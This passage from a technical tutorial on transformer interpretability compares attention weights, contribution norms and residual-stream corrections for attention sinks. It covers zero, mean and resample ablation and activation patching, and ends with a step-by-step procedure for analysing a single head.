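| cat | 1.12 | −0.90 |
| sat | 0.07 | −0.06 |

In head A, "cat" gets more than 1 because it also makes up for what [BOS] cancels. In head B, "cat" has a negative contribution weight, although it pushes "sat" in the same direction as in head A. The sign changes because the sink's vector is larger than the rest combined, so the output points in the sink's direction. A negative value means that a token's vector points against the total output, so the reader has to know what that total is.

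The formula also gives very large values when contributions nearly cancel. Two opposite contributions of lengths 1 and 0.9 leave an output of length 0.1, and their contribution weights are 10 and −9. This is most likely in heads with strong sinks, whose outputs are short.

Another version of the method avoids most of this by using the whole layer's output instead of the single head's. The values then add up to 1 across all heads and tokens combined. If the layer's output has length 2 and points the same way as "cat", then "cat" gets 0.23 in head A and 0.02 in head B. This version correctly shows a dormant head as pale.

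Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the layer version on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored every token in each head by its average contribution to later tokens, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity. With a good score, perplexity should rise a lot when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed and little when the lowest-scoring ones are. They compared four scores: attention weights, attention weights times value length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and contribution weights without their sign.

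Contribution weights did best for all four models on mathematics problems, and the results were similar on web text. Attention weights generally did worst. The advantage of contribution weights shrank when the researchers ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer. The scores leave out the sign, so the test supports using the size of contribution weights but not using negative values to find tokens that suppress something.

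The main test left the sinks in place. When sinks could be removed too, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once, because these tokens were the sinks. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights did more gradual damage, because the sinks ranked lower. In Qwen3-8B, removing the tokens with low scores also hurt the model, because most scoring methods gave low scores to some of its several sinks. A small contribution therefore doesn't mean that a model can do without the token.

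In a further analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explains 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Multiplying attention weight by the length of the value vector raises this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raises it to 83%. For the first token, attention weight explains only 8%. So a plot of norms corrects the sink's size but still misses much of the variation among the other tokens.

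The measures also give different figures for how much the first token contributes. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, its share is 63% by attention weight, 15% after weighting by value length, and 24% by contribution weight. The paper reports 71%, 16% and 14% for both the 3-billion and 8-billion models, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

### Adding the residual stream and normalisation

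All the plots so far leave out the token's own vector, which the residual stream carries past the heads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added it for BERT and its relative RoBERTa. These models add the heads' outputs to the token's vector and then apply layer normalisation. Normalisation looks like an obstacle, because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum. But once the model has run, that standard deviation is a known number, so the normalised vector still splits into one term per token. If $y = \sum_j y_j$ is the vector before normalisation, then

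$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma \;+\; \beta$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's coordinates, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the full sum, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. The split is exact, apart from $\beta$, which belongs to no token.

Kobayashi and colleagues then compared the length of the vector a token receives from other tokens with the length of the vector it keeps from itself. Their mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two. The table gives this ratio as a percentage, averaged over all tokens and layers on Wikipedia text.

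| What the measure includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Contribution norms | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with the token's own vector counted as half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Contribution norms and the token's own vector | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

When the whole attention block is included, less than a fifth of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, and the plot becomes nearly diagonal. A reader looking at attention weights alone would conclude that almost all of the vector comes from them. The third row uses the assumption behind attention rollout, which overstates the contribution from other tokens by a factor of more than two.

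Later work supports this. *GlobEnc* (2022) extends the method to BERT's whole encoder layer and interprets the low ratios as a sign that the model preserves token vectors more than it mixes them. *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026) found the same sharp drop in recommendation models with a causal mask, where adding the residual stream also changed the ratio far more than adding layer normalisation did.

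This correction gives the most realistic picture of how much an attention layer changes a token, but it is poorly suited to studying a single head because it adds up all the heads. The diagonal can also make the other cells as faint as a sink does. Those cells can still matter when the ratio is low, because small changes can build up over 12 layers. Kobayashi and colleagues left out the feed-forward layers, which can amplify or shrink what a head adds.

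### Ablation and patching

Even a well-corrected plot shows only what a head adds. To test whether the model uses it, researchers replace the head's output and measure how the prediction changes. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores each head by the average length of its output, then sets the output of single heads to zero to measure their effect.

Setting a head's output to zero is called zero ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice and can push the model far from its usual activations, and recommends two alternatives. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text. Both remove the information that varies between texts and keep what is constant.

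Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is useful for heads with sinks. A dormant head adds nearly the same short vector, $s\,c$, at most tokens. Zero ablation removes that vector, while mean ablation mostly keeps it. If only zero ablation harms the model, the model probably relies on the vector but not on information the head takes from the text. If both harm it, the head is probably moving information that matters.

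Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same idea. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test a head, a researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the head's output, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. The researcher checks whether the model's scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so the test can only detect parts of the model that respond to which landmark is named.

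The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting a head's output from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the head is necessary for the original answer, while putting its original output into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The first test would miss two heads that can each do the job alone, and the second would miss two heads that are both needed, because in each case swapping only one head has little effect.

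Models contain backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the backup typically restores only part of the effect, about 0.7 of it in one study, so the rest is usually still visible. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head is idle. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that the opposite error is also possible, because a patch can change the model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway.

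Blocking [BOS] before the softmax sets its attention weight to zero, but it also makes the other weights grow, as they do when the first tokens drop out of the cache. In head B, the contribution of "cat" rises from 0.045 to 2.25. Because this makes a nearly inactive head active, any damage is weak evidence of what the head normally does. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this problem, because the other weights stay the same and the head's output loses only $s\,c$.

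Deleting [BOS] from the input disturbs every head at once. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) reports on a model trained with [BOS] always at the front. Deleting the token cut the model's sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which increased its perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A second model, trained without [BOS], had the same 2.69 loss and a sink rate of 65%. Good predictions therefore did not require the token, but the first model had come to depend on it.

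Results for a group of heads don't always hold for each head in it. When Mudarisov and colleagues removed heads according to their main contributing token, Gemma-7B did far worse than the other models until the researchers kept head 12 of its first layer in every test. A reader who wants to know what one head does has to ablate that head.

### A procedure for one head

1. **Check [BOS].** Look at the list of tokens that the model received, not the text that went in. If the developers trained the model with [BOS] at the front, the list should start with it.

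2. **Read the sink share.** Note how much attention each token gives the sink, and look for other sinks further along the text. Compare the share with an even split, which is 1% at token 100. Mark the gaps in the stripe.

3. **Plot the contributions.** Use contribution norms, with the same colour scale for every head and input. If several tokens have large norms, compute contribution weights for the whole layer to see whether they cancel. A plot of rescaled weights is fine for finding out which words the head prefers, as long as it also gives the hidden share.

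4. **Compare an input where the head is active with one where it is dormant.** For the Llama 2-7B head that Guo and colleagues studied, these would be computer code and Wikipedia text. A head that looks for repeated phrases needs a text that contains some.

5. **Ablate the head on both inputs.** Replace its output with zero and, in a separate run, with its mean. Measure the loss at the tokens where the stripe fades separately from the loss at the others, because an average over the whole text can hide a head that acts at one token in a hundred. If the loss rises only at those tokens, the plot and the experiment agree. If it rises everywhere under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the model is using the head's constant output. If it doesn't rise at all, the head may be idle on these texts, or a backup head may have replaced it. Ablating the likely backups together with the head can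 distinguish the two.
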